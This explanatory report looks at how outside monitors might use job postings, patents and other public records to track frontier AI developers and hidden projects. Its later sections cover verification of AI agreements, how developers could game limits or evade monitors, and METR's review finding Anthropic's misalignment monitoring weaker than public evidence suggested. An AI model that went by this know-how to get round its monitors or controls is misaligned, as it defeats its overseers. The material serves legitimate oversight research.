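Companies that depend on trade secrets tend to write shorter job postings and leave their names off more often, but they still list the skills they want. A monitor can therefore learn more about the kind of work than about the specific project. Postings can also mislead for reasons that have little to do with secrecy, because employers leave old ones up, hire people without advertising, and increasingly use AI agents for work that would once have required new staff.

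### What a detailed posting gives away

A detailed job posting helps the right people recognise the job and apply, but rivals can read it too. *Disclosing Labor Demand* (Sran, 2025) studies how US manufacturers handle this trade-off. The paper's 2023 draft gives an example from Twitter, which advertised in July 2020 for an engineer to join a new team, codenamed Gryphon, that was building a subscription platform. Journalists spotted the posting, and Twitter's shares rose by more than 8%. Within a couple of hours the company had removed all mention of subscriptions, though it later restored the original text. The edit came too late to hide anything, and anyone who had saved both versions could see which details Twitter considered sensitive.

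NVIDIA made a similar mistake in December 2016, when a job posting for a marketing manager revealed a new graphics card. The company deleted the posting after press coverage.

A company can reveal less of its plans by writing vague job postings, but it may then get fewer applicants. Sran cites recruitment research in which 3% of people who clicked on a posting of under 1,000 characters went on to apply, compared with 12% to 15% for postings of about 5,000 characters. Some of that gap may come from differences in the jobs. Companies also have a legal reason to be vague, because they can't claim as a trade secret something they have already made public. A New York recruitment firm lost protection for its client list after naming clients in its job postings.

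### Shorter postings after a trade-secrets law

Sran analysed nearly three million online job postings from more than 6,000 US manufacturers between 2014 and 2017. Manufacturers suited the study because they rely heavily on trade secrets.

Sran measured specificity by comparing the word counts of postings for the same job that required the same number of specialised skills, the same degree and the same experience. If two companies each want a mechanical engineer with five specialised skills, a degree and the same amount of experience, the longer posting probably includes more about the project and what the engineer will do. Sran also measured whether postings were anonymous. Anonymous postings omit the employer's name, usually because a recruiter placed them.

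Companies with more to hide wrote shorter postings and posted anonymously more often. Privately held companies used about 3% fewer words than public companies of similar size hiring for the same job in the same industry and month. Among public companies, those with more permissions from the US financial regulator to redact their filings also wrote shorter postings. In industries that rely heavily on secrecy, such as chemicals and electronics, the share of anonymous postings was about four percentage points higher, a large difference given that only about 5% of postings for innovation jobs were anonymous overall.

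These comparisons can't rule out other differences between the companies, so Sran also looked at what happened when the law changed. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, signed in May 2016, let companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. This gave them more reason to invest in secret work and to keep quiet about it. Sran compared postings for innovation jobs, such as engineers, computer scientists and managers, with postings for other jobs, such as sales and production, before and after the law.

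After the law, the number of specialised skills requested in postings for innovation jobs rose by about 6% relative to the other postings. Nearly half of that increase came from a change in the mix of jobs. But the innovation postings became about 3% shorter relative to the others, once Sran controlled for the skills and other requirements.

Companies may have shortened innovation postings less where workers were scarce. Sran sorted cities by how long employers there had taken to fill each kind of job in 2015. Innovation postings became 3.0% shorter where jobs had filled fastest and 1.1% shorter where they had filled slowest, and the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that the two differ is only suggestive, because a gap that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

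The law's effect was also small. The average innovation posting had 554 words, so a 3% cut is only about 15 words, though that's enough to remove a codename or a sentence about a product.

Word count is also a crude measure, because much of a job ad could be boilerplate. Work Shift cites an analysis in which a typical ad had about 1,000 words, fewer than 200 of them arguably about skills. Comparing innovation jobs with other jobs should remove boilerplate changes that affect both, but it can't show which sentences disappeared.

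New projects are also uncertain, so managers may have had less to write about them. Sran tested this by adding controls for business uncertainty, and the result barely changed, so the secrecy explanation seems reasonable, at least for manufacturers.

### Why competition can make postings more specific

Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Technological peer pressure and skill specificity of job postings* that companies facing intense technological competition gave more specific skill requirements for technical jobs, which at first seems to be the opposite of hiding their plans. The effect was weaker among companies that relied on trade secrets or had many competitors nearby, and stronger among those that made only incremental innovations.

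George Mason University's *In Silicon Valley, human capital trumps intellectual capital* uses the example of a bank to show what a more specific job ad can reveal. The bank could advertise for someone to build machine-learning tools, or it could ask for experience using random forests, a type of algorithm, to predict credit card defaults across a portfolio. The second version attracts better-matched applicants, but it also shows rivals how the bank assesses risk.

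According to the university, companies under intense competition disclosed 27 more specific skills on average. That figure is probably a total across all of a company's ads in a year, because the researchers added up their scores by company and year, and innovation postings in Sran's sample asked for only about 11 specialised skills each. The researchers found the same pattern for senior jobs in marketing and finance, but not for cleaners or kitchen staff. They suspect that companies making breakthroughs disclose less because they have more to lose.

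Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Cao and colleagues measured how specific the skills were, while Sran held the number of skills constant and counted the words. A company can name the algorithm an applicant must know without naming the product that will use it. The manufacturers in Sran's study did roughly this after the 2016 law, asking for more skills while using fewer words to describe the work.

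Neither study covers frontier AI developers specifically, and the findings have mixed implications for them. Fierce competition for staff should encourage detailed postings. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes top researchers moving repeatedly between the leading developers despite enormous pay. But developers also rely on trade secrets, and many are based close together in San Francisco. Cao and colleagues found that both factors were associated with a weaker effect.

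How easily a developer can hide a project probably depends on whether the skills it needs reveal the project. A developer that needs a camera-driver engineer has to mention cameras. But a researcher working on a secret training method may need the same programming and mathematics as one working on a well-known method, so the developer can leave out the method and still attract suitable people. This would help explain why postings have revealed more about products and inputs than about models' capabilities.

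Job titles can also be vague. Allwork.Space notes that AI companies are hiring "members of technical staff" for jobs that don't fit one description. Someone who sorts postings by title can't tell whether the new hire will train models, build a product or run servers.

Companies may also publicise their hiring to retain current staff. Roh, an accounting researcher at McGill University, found that companies disclose more when competition for talent intensifies, including through press releases about jobs, and the evidence suggests that they do this partly to stop staff from leaving. An upbeat announcement about a growing team may therefore be a poor guide to how fast the team is growing.

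### How many postings are ghost jobs?

A ghost job is a posting that the employer isn't actively trying to fill. The recruiting-software company Greenhouse classed about 19% of postings as ghost jobs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Allwork.Space's *Nearly 1 in 5 Job Ads May Be Fake "Ghost Jobs"* (2026). Greenhouse counted postings that had received at least one application but led to no interviews, tests or other hiring activity. The usual range is 18% to 22%, according to Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026).

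Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, reached a similar figure by a very different method. Ng collected 269,347 English-language job interview reviews from Glassdoor. A language model labelled a sample of 2,000 according to whether they suggested a ghost job, and a smaller model trained on those labels classified the rest. The smaller model flagged 21% of the reviews, while a keyword search flagged only 1.6%.

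The 21% figure is weak evidence. Ng had no independent record of which jobs were real, and acknowledges that some applicants may have lost to a better candidate. The model flagged 74.8% of the reviews that described a negative experience, so it may partly have been detecting unhappy applicants. Ng preferred the higher figure partly because it was closer to an expert's statistic that half of postings don't lead to a hire. But that half can include real jobs that went unfilled.

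Ng's figure doesn't confirm Greenhouse's either. Greenhouse counts a posting as a ghost job only if nobody gets an interview, whereas Ng's reviews come from people describing their interviews. The two methods cover mostly different jobs, so their similar results are probably a coincidence.

The Congressional Research Service's *"Ghost" Job Postings* (2025) notes that there are no official figures. The industry's estimates come from companies that sell hiring services, and some disclose little about their methods.

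Recruiters interviewed by SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff, doubt that many employers post fake jobs on purpose. They describe managers who put hiring on hold, recruiters who forget to remove an ad, and companies that must advertise a job even when they have chosen an internal candidate. Recruiters have an interest in defending their profession, but these explanations are plausible. They matter to a monitor because some of these postings are still good evidence about the company, even though they all waste applicants' time.

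| Why the posting is up | Is the company trying to hire? | What a monitor can still learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company filled the job but left the ad up | not any more | the work was real, though the posting is out of date |
| The ad is "evergreen" and always open | when a good candidate appears | the company needs the skill, but the date means little |
| The company paused or cancelled hiring | no | it planned the work and may have dropped it |
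| A manager has chosen an internal candidate | only on paper | the job exists, but the team may draw on existing staff |
| The company wants to look as if it is growing | no | very little |

A company could deliberately mislead monitors by posting fake jobs to look as if it is growing. SHRM mentions surveys in which recruiters and managers gave this reason for posting them. Gutierrez and colleagues found that investors respond to job postings, so a company preparing to sell shares has an extra incentive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public and that OpenAI was also moving towards selling shares to ordinary investors. None of this is evidence that either company has inflated its postings.

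Ghost jobs affect conclusions drawn from one posting more than they affect trends. If the ghost rate fell from 22% to 18%, the top and bottom of Greenhouse's usual range, the number of real jobs per 100 postings would rise from 78 to 82. That increase of about 5% is far too small to explain the growth in go-to-market jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ghost jobs could still distort a comparison between job categories if they were much more common in one of them.

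### Postings that stay open longest

Postings for the jobs that most interest monitors tend to stay up longest. Hotfix's *One in three tech jobs is still up 60 days after posting* (2026) tracked 13,434 technology jobs posted between late February and late April 2026.

| Type of job | Postings tracked | Still up after 60 days | Still up after 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware engineering | 159 | 69.2% | 29.6% |
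| Machine-learning engineering | 495 | 49.5% | 19.6% |
| Account executive (sales) | 955 | 37.0% | 16.1% |
| Recruiting | 298 | 23.2% | 8.7% |

Hotfix, a job board, calls all long-lived postings ghost jobs but acknowledges it can't tell filled jobs from those an employer never meant to fill. Hardware and machine-learning jobs may also take longer to fill.

Differences in how long postings stay up can distort comparisons between categories in a one-day count. If a developer adds hardware and sales jobs at the same rate, but the hardware postings stay up twice as long, hardware will look like twice as big a priority. OpenAI's 21 chip roles in March 2026 may therefore reflect slow recruitment as well as strong demand.

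New laws could make postings easier to interpret. New York lawmakers have passed a bill that would require employers to say when they expect to fill an advertised job and to remove the posting afterwards. In Ontario, rules due to take effect in 2026 require most employers to disclose whether a posting is for an existing vacancy. If developers comply, monitors can distinguish current openings from evergreen ads in those places.

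### Hiring without a posting

Companies may fill their most important positions without advertising them. When Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory in July 2025, it made direct offers of up to hundreds of millions of dollars to researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. News outlets reported these offers, but a count of Meta's job postings would have missed them.

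Companies also hire groups of colleagues. In January 2026, OpenAI rehired two co-founders of the AI start-up Thinking Machines and another member of the start-up's founding team (Fortune, 2026). An OpenAI executive announced the hires on social media and explained who would report to whom, which is more than a job posting usually reveals about an organisation.

A company can add a whole team at once by buying another company. OpenAI acquired hardware designers when it bought io, so its later device postings showed only the jobs that were still open. Anyone who used those postings to estimate the team's size would have underestimated it.

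Hires made through referrals are harder to see. The Verge Today quotes Zhang, of the AI start-up Decagon, saying that the senior people among its first 100 hires were "all just people I knew". Another start-up, Unify, pools its employees' LinkedIn contacts to find candidates. Frontier developers are much larger, but their senior researchers often know one another, so the companies can probably recruit the same way.

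Corporate ownership also blurs hiring plans. SpaceX now owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware, so a SpaceX posting for a power engineer could be for a rocket site or an AI data centre. Someone who follows only xAI's careers page could miss work that SpaceX does for xAI. Searching for a developer's name will also miss anonymous postings.

### Contractors and data vendors

AI developers outsource some of the work of training a model to data vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit people to write, solve and grade tasks. The vendors often need specialists, such as doctors, lawyers or programmers, and have to describe the work well enough to attract them.

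These postings could be informative about capabilities, unlike most of the developers' own postings. If a vendor suddenly advertises for hundreds of tax accountants to write difficult problems and mark the answers, at least one customer probably wants a model that is better at tax. The customer needs the data to train the model, so the posting could appear before the model does.

A monitor would find it much harder to work out which developer had ordered the data. Vendors usually keep their customers' names confidential, and several developers may buy similar data. The data might also be for testing a model rather than training it, or the vendor might be recruiting before it has a customer. Vendor postings are therefore probably better evidence of where the whole industry is heading than of one company's plans.

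### When AI agents replace new hires

Staff numbers leave out the work that AI agents do, and a simple formula shows how large the error could be. Let N be the number of staff, a the number of hours agents work for each hour an employee works, and p the value of an agent's hour compared with an employee's. Then:

Total effort = N × (1 + a × p)

According to Wilmers and colleagues, a is six for interactive agents at Anthropic, but outsiders don't know p. The table shows what happens at an imaginary developer with 1,000 staff if agent hours rise from one to six per employee hour and nobody joins or leaves.

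| Value of an agent's hour (p) | Effort at one agent hour | Effort at six agent hours | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 1,600 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 167% |

A monitor who tracked only staff numbers would see no change in either case. The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking the agents' work, and more effort doesn't guarantee better results.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a town hall in January that the company would slow its growth because AI let employees do much more (Gairola, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring*). According to Futurism, he said the right approach was to "hire more slowly but keep hiring".

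The evidence from the following months doesn't show a dramatic slowdown. In March, Tetley (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 staff to about 8,000 by the end of the year, an increase of 78%. OpenAI also had roughly as many open roles in August as in March. The company may have changed its mind or originally planned to grow even faster. Either way, a monitor who took Altman's statement at face value would probably have expected fewer openings.

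Even a clear fall in hiring would be hard to interpret. Futurism linked Altman's remarks to OpenAI's quarterly losses of billions of dollars. A developer might advertise fewer research jobs because agents are doing the work, because it is short of money, or because it has abandoned a project. Its research could be speeding up in the first case and slowing down in the other two.

Anthropic's size suggests that a small workforce can now support a very large business. According to Mentat's unsigned article *The first frontier lab files* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 5,000 staff when its revenue was similar to what Google earned with about 32,000. But the two companies reached that revenue many years apart and sell different things, so AI agents can't explain the whole difference in staffing. Revenue is also a poor measure of how much research each employee does.

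The problem will probably be worst for research and coding jobs, where agents can already do much of the work. It may spread to some hardware jobs, since OpenAI and Broadcom used AI to automate part of their chip design. Postings for jobs building data centres, negotiating power contracts or running a factory should remain a better guide to how much of that work a company is doing, at least until machines can do those jobs too.

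## How could monitors use patents and hiring data?

Patents and job postings can help a monitor decide what to investigate next. Anyone can read them, and they cover companies that refuse to cooperate with evaluators. But they probably wouldn't reveal a project that a company or government was trying hard to hide, and a monitor can learn much less from them about a model's capabilities than an evaluator inside the company can.

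### Who would monitor, and why

AI security institutes are government bodies that test models for dangerous abilities. The EU AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, examine models and developers' safety claims, sometimes with access from the developer. These groups, intelligence services and outside researchers would each ask different questions.

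| Monitor | A question it might ask | How patents and postings could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI security institute | Which abilities should we prepare to test? | jobs building training environments hint at what a developer wants its models to do |
| EU AI Office | Has a developer left something out of its disclosures? | a posting that conflicts with a disclosure is a reason to request documents |
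| Intelligence service | Which chips is a foreign developer using, and where? | postings name hardware, software and sites |
| Evaluator | What should we ask to see inside the company? | postings name teams and describe their work |
| Independent researcher | Is the company doing what it says in public? | other people can check the same evidence |

These monitors can tolerate different error rates. If an institute prepares a test for an ability that no developer was pursuing, it might lose two weeks of work. If a government uses a job ad to wrongly accuse another country of breaking an AI agreement, the agreement might collapse. The institute could reasonably act on a 20% chance that a developer is pursuing the ability, while the government would need far stronger evidence before making an accusation.

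### How much should one signal change an estimate?

Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is building a particular product. If it is, there is a 60% chance that a cluster of related job postings will appear. If it isn't, there is still a 5% chance, perhaps because the company needs the same skills for something else. These numbers are invented.

In 1,000 such cases, the developer would be building X in 200, and 120 of those would produce a cluster of postings. Another 40 clusters would come from the 800 cases where it isn't building X. The developer is therefore building X in 120 of the 160 cases with a cluster, so seeing one raises the estimate from 20% to 75%. It is also building X in 80 of the 840 cases without a cluster, so seeing none lowers the estimate to about 10%.

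Patents provide different evidence about a developer that rarely files them. Suppose monitors would see a relevant patent 5% of the time if the developer is building X and 1% of the time if it isn't.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if building X | Chance if not | Estimate if seen | Estimate if not seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cluster of postings | 60% | 5% | 75% | about 10% |
| Patent | 5% | 1% | 56% | about 19% |

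Finding a patent would change the monitor's estimate a lot, but the monitor has less than a 2% chance of finding one. If it finds none, the estimate barely changes.

The result for job postings depends heavily on the 5% false-alarm rate, which is the number a monitor is least likely to know. If the rate were 20%, the same cluster would raise the estimate only to 43%. The best way to measure the rate is to record every cluster and whether it proved to be a false alarm.

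How the monitor came to look at X also matters. Someone who scans a careers page for anything unusual is checking for many possible projects at once, most of them unlikely. If each has a 2% chance of being real, a cluster raises that to about 20%, so about four out of five alarms would be false. Investigating those alarms would still find real projects about ten times as often as picking projects at random.

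Monitors can easily count the same evidence twice. The cluster in the example is 12 times as likely if the developer is building X as if it isn't, which changes the odds from 1:4 to 3:1. A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise them to 36:1, a probability of 97%. But three news articles about one job posting count as one signal, and so do ten postings that a recruiter wrote from the same template.

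### A monitoring procedure

A small team could track the main developers. Two people wrote Epoch AI's study of US developers' postings and three wrote its study of Chinese ones. The work could go as follows:

1. Save every posting on each developer's careers page once a day, with its full text, department, location and any machine-readable dates. Keep each edited version, and note when a posting disappears.
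2. Maintain a list of the names each developer uses, including its subsidiaries, affiliates and acquisitions, and match patents and postings to it.
3. Label each new posting by the work it describes, and flag groups of postings that are unusual for that company.
4. Write down the possible explanations for each group, and a dated prediction with a probability.
5. Look for independent evidence in papers, building permits, satellite images, procurement records and financial filings.
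6. When the deadline passes, score the prediction and update the false-alarm rate.

The archive should also record each failed download. Otherwise a broken program could look like a hiring freeze.

Monitors need an up-to-date list of the company names under which each developer's patents might appear. A search for "DeepSeek" misses the patents its affiliate holds, SpaceX now owns xAI, and most of Anthropic's patents came from IBM. The list should also record when ownership changed, so that monitors don't credit a company with work it only bought years later. To find patents under unfamiliar company names, monitors can search for inventors who are named on a developer's research papers. Many people share a name, so a match should also require something else in common, such as a co-author or a city.

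For the third step, a language model could label postings quickly, but somebody should check a random sample by hand. The monitor also needs a threshold for what counts as unusual. Suppose a developer normally posts two hardware jobs a month. Chance alone will produce five or more in about 5% of months, so a monitor watching 20 similar job categories would get about one false alarm a month for each company. Requiring the postings to share a specific new skill, such as writing camera drivers, would remove many of these false alarms.

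The most important part of the fourth step is writing the prediction before looking for confirmation, since the analysts of early 2026 did best on projects that were already in the news. Writing it first prevents a monitor from later reinterpreting the postings without saying so.

#### What the other sources can confirm

Wu and colleagues found a DeepSeek posting for a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia. A monitor could follow up by looking for planning or power permits in the region, and then for construction in satellite images. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because AI chips give off a lot of heat. It also suggests estimating a site's computing power from its electricity use. These methods can show that a large data centre exists and is operating, but not which company's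 models it runs.

Private groups can do some of this work. The same paper notes that the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial satellite images to find new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

Procurement records are better for checking sales plans. According to Denain and Hutcheson, xAI was advertising in March for staff in London and Dubai to sell to governments. Some of Z.ai's postings named government bodies and state-owned companies as target customers. If those efforts succeed, public contracts or tenders may show who bought what. Finding no contract would be weaker evidence, because governments often keep defence and intelligence purchases secret.

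Financial filings are a newer source for frontier developers. Anthropic has filed a prospectus with the US financial regulator (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A prospectus should be better evidence about spending and suppliers than a job posting, which a company can reword whenever it likes, because the company faces legal liability if it misleads investors about something important. It can still leave out technical details that rivals would want.

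Research papers remain the best check on methods, when developers publish them, and they often include test results.

### Outsiders overestimated Claude's training compute

Even monitors who combine many public sources can badly misjudge the inputs to AI development. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

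An outsider can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the length of the training run. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 58,000 for 50 days. A satellite image can help estimate the number of chips in a building. It can't show how many of them were used to train one model, or for how long, because the same chips could have been serving customers.

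Another approach is to work backwards from prices. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates model sizes, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 operations, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Nesov halved the figure to 25,000 H100s. Nesov had based the original guess partly on what Anthropic probably earned from running the models, which depends on their size and on how efficiently the chips run. Nesov had also assumed that Anthropic trained them with low-precision arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations a second. Several combinations of these assumptions could fit the same price.

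Kaplan's statement covers most but not all of the year's models. Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations.

Patents and job postings wouldn't have corrected the estimates. Job applicants don't need to know how many operations a training run uses.

backslashN argued that if frontier models need less computing than outsiders thought, agreements that rely on tracking large groups of chips will be harder to enforce. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities require, which could be much more than a typical Claude model used. If backslashN is right, monitors will have to rely more on evidence about people to find hidden projects.

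### Could these records expose a hidden project?

The best-known success of this kind came from a gap in published research. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, read some recent foreign scientific journals. He had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, so he looked for articles on nuclear fission and found that they had stopped appearing. He concluded that Western physicists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union restart its own research. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed that the Western project existed.

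He was right about the journals. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement calling for the release of research that American physicists had withheld during the war.

The silence was informative because an innocent cause was so unlikely. Physicists had published nearly 100 papers on fission in the year after its discovery, and interest in such a promising subject wouldn't normally vanish. If the war had interrupted the research, other areas of physics should have gone quiet too. To use invented numbers, if Flyorov had initially put the chance of a secret project at 20%, and this silence was 90% likely with such a project and 5% likely without one, his estimate would have risen to 82%.

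A frontier AI developer's silence about a method is weak evidence of a secret project, because developers already withhold their training methods to protect them from competitors. If silence is 90% likely when there is a secret project and 70% likely when there isn't, it raises a 20% estimate that the project exists to only 24%. A lack of job postings can be equally uninformative, as Anthropic's chip programme recently showed.

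A sudden change would be better evidence than years of silence. If DeepSeek stopped publishing details of its models, that would be a break from its usual practice, though commercial secrecy could also explain it. Flyorov's inference had limits that would apply today. The missing papers were evidence that a project existed, but they didn't show where it was, how far it had got or whether it would work. His success also doesn't show how reliable such inferences are, because people who wrongly suspected a secret weapon from a gap in a journal have been forgotten.

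#### Looking for missing people

A monitor could look for researchers who have dropped out of public view, as well as for missing papers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A government could keep a list of that length and notice when several specialists in the same subject stopped publishing, speaking at conferences or updating their profiles.

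However, most researchers who drop out of public view would have ordinary reasons. Suppose a monitor follows 10,000 researchers, and 2% of them disappear from view each year because they change jobs, retire or lose interest in social media. If a secret project recruits another 50, the monitor will have about 250 people to investigate, and 200 of them will have nothing to do with the project. A group would stand out more if its members had all worked on one problem and disappeared within a few months of each other.

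A list of researchers is also easy to abuse. Scher warns that tools for checking compliance with AI agreements could be used for political repression or excessive surveillance. Publishing the names would help companies poach researchers and foreign governments target them, so an independent group should probably publish only totals.

#### What verification proposals rely on

Researchers who study how to enforce international AI agreements expect open sources to reveal little about a well-hidden project. Scher catalogues 28 methods of checking compliance with restrictions on AI research, and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most likely to find covert work. Monitoring public research would mainly catch people who weren't hiding their work, such as those who broke the rules for ideological reasons and published their results.

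Scher's catalogue lists hiring under financial intelligence. A government might find a secret project by tracing its salary payments or chip rentals, even if the project never advertised a job. Journalists and academics can't normally see these payments.

Small experiments would be especially hard to find. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes far more computing power, which gives monitors a better chance of detecting it.

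The proposals also give examples of what governments can offer insiders. Scher points to a US programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 1949 US law that let up to 100 defectors a year settle in the country with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year.

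Unlike interviews, intelligence gathering may not need the other side's cooperation, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. The paper adds that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. According to Scher, the IAEA also collects scientific papers systematically, so it combines open sources with information that only governments can get.

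Patents and job postings could play a similar supporting role. A state that wanted to hide an AI project could staff it without advertising and keep its patent applications secret. But a known company with an unannounced project often has to recruit outsiders, and may need a skill that reveals what the project is. OpenAI's consumer device was a partly hidden project of this kind. Postings are much more likely to expose such a project than to expose a secret government laboratory.

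Tracking hiring and relocation could become harder as AI takes over more research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time an international agreement takes effect. These systems leave no job applications or changes of address to track, and a covert project that relied on them would need chips and electricity more than people.

### How developers would adapt

If governments or investors acted on what they saw on a careers page, developers would have more reason to control what appears there. They could shorten the postings, recruit through agencies, move existing staff, ask a supplier to hire, or post misleading ads. In the earlier example, suppose these changes cut the chance of a visible cluster from 60% to 20% when the developer is building X, and raised the chance of a false one from 5% to 10%.

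| | Estimate after a cluster | Estimate after no cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before developers adapt | 75% | about 10% |
| After developers adapt | 33% | about 18% |

A monitor that kept using the old probabilities would give a 75% chance of being real to a project that had only a 33% chance, and would be too quick to dismiss projects that left no trace.

Vague job ads attract fewer applicants, so most developers probably wouldn't write them just to confuse a few researchers. They might if a posting could trigger an investigation or move the share price. They would also protect their most sensitive projects first, which are the ones monitors care about most.

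Companies can game technical measures too. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to train models that scored better than the limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They expect subtler tricks to be harder to spot, so the limits would need either good faith from developers or skilled auditors who could read the training code and data.

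An outside monitor has no way to audit a job posting like this. It can make adaptation harder in other ways:

- It can keep its list of warning signs private. Governments can do this easily, but researchers who publish their methods can't.
- It can seal its predictions. A researcher can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a file now and the file itself later, which proves that nobody changed the prediction in between.
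- It can give more weight to records that are expensive to fake, such as power connections, large purchases and construction.
- It can watch for the adaptation. If a company's hardware postings suddenly become half as long while its sales postings stay the same, it may have something new to protect.

The last of these is Flyorov's method again, and has the same weakness. A new recruitment manager could have rewritten the hardware template.

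### What direct access adds

Laws can require developers to disclose information that never appears in job postings. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Kaplan's statement. The EU AI Office can therefore ask how much compute a developer used, which outsiders have to guess. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public doesn't automatically see those summaries, and neither law requires a company to publish its product plans.

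Legal disclosure can also leave developers a lot of freedom. Mowshowitz relays AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

Even so, one company document can reveal more about capabilities than a year of job postings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses an unreleased system called Model 2 and describes it as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model at the time. Job postings from before Mythos Preview gave no clear sign that a model with unusual hacking abilities was already in use. But Anthropic wrote the report and decided what to leave out of the public version.

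METR's reviews show how much independent readers can add. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals it didn't intend. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

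The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only public records would have been too optimistic. The reviewers' access was still limited, since they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions.

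Anthropic then gave METR much wider access. On 15 October 2026, it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). METR published two documents in November after an assessment with extensive access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

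According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Direct access gave METR better evidence than any outsider had, but readers couldn't check much of the reasoning and largely have to trust METR's judgment. Patents and job postings are weak evidence, but anyone can examine them.

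More data doesn't always settle how to interpret it. METR estimated that AI itself was responsible for 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the true share was below half, because Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more computing power for experiments. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues more generally that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove.

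#### Voluntary disclosure

Developers sometimes release technical data even when no law or evaluator requires it. When Pachocki proposed the perplexity limits, OpenAI published results for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the measure had been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Kaplan responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own curve. The March study of job postings, which Denain also co-wrote, contained no comparable evidence about capabilities.

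This is much closer to what a capabilities monitor needs, but the measure covers only the first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. OpenAI also chose the test data, which came from its own code. Companies may stop publishing such figures because they help competitors. Pachocki acknowledged this drawback but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

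#### Government evaluators, and companies that refuse

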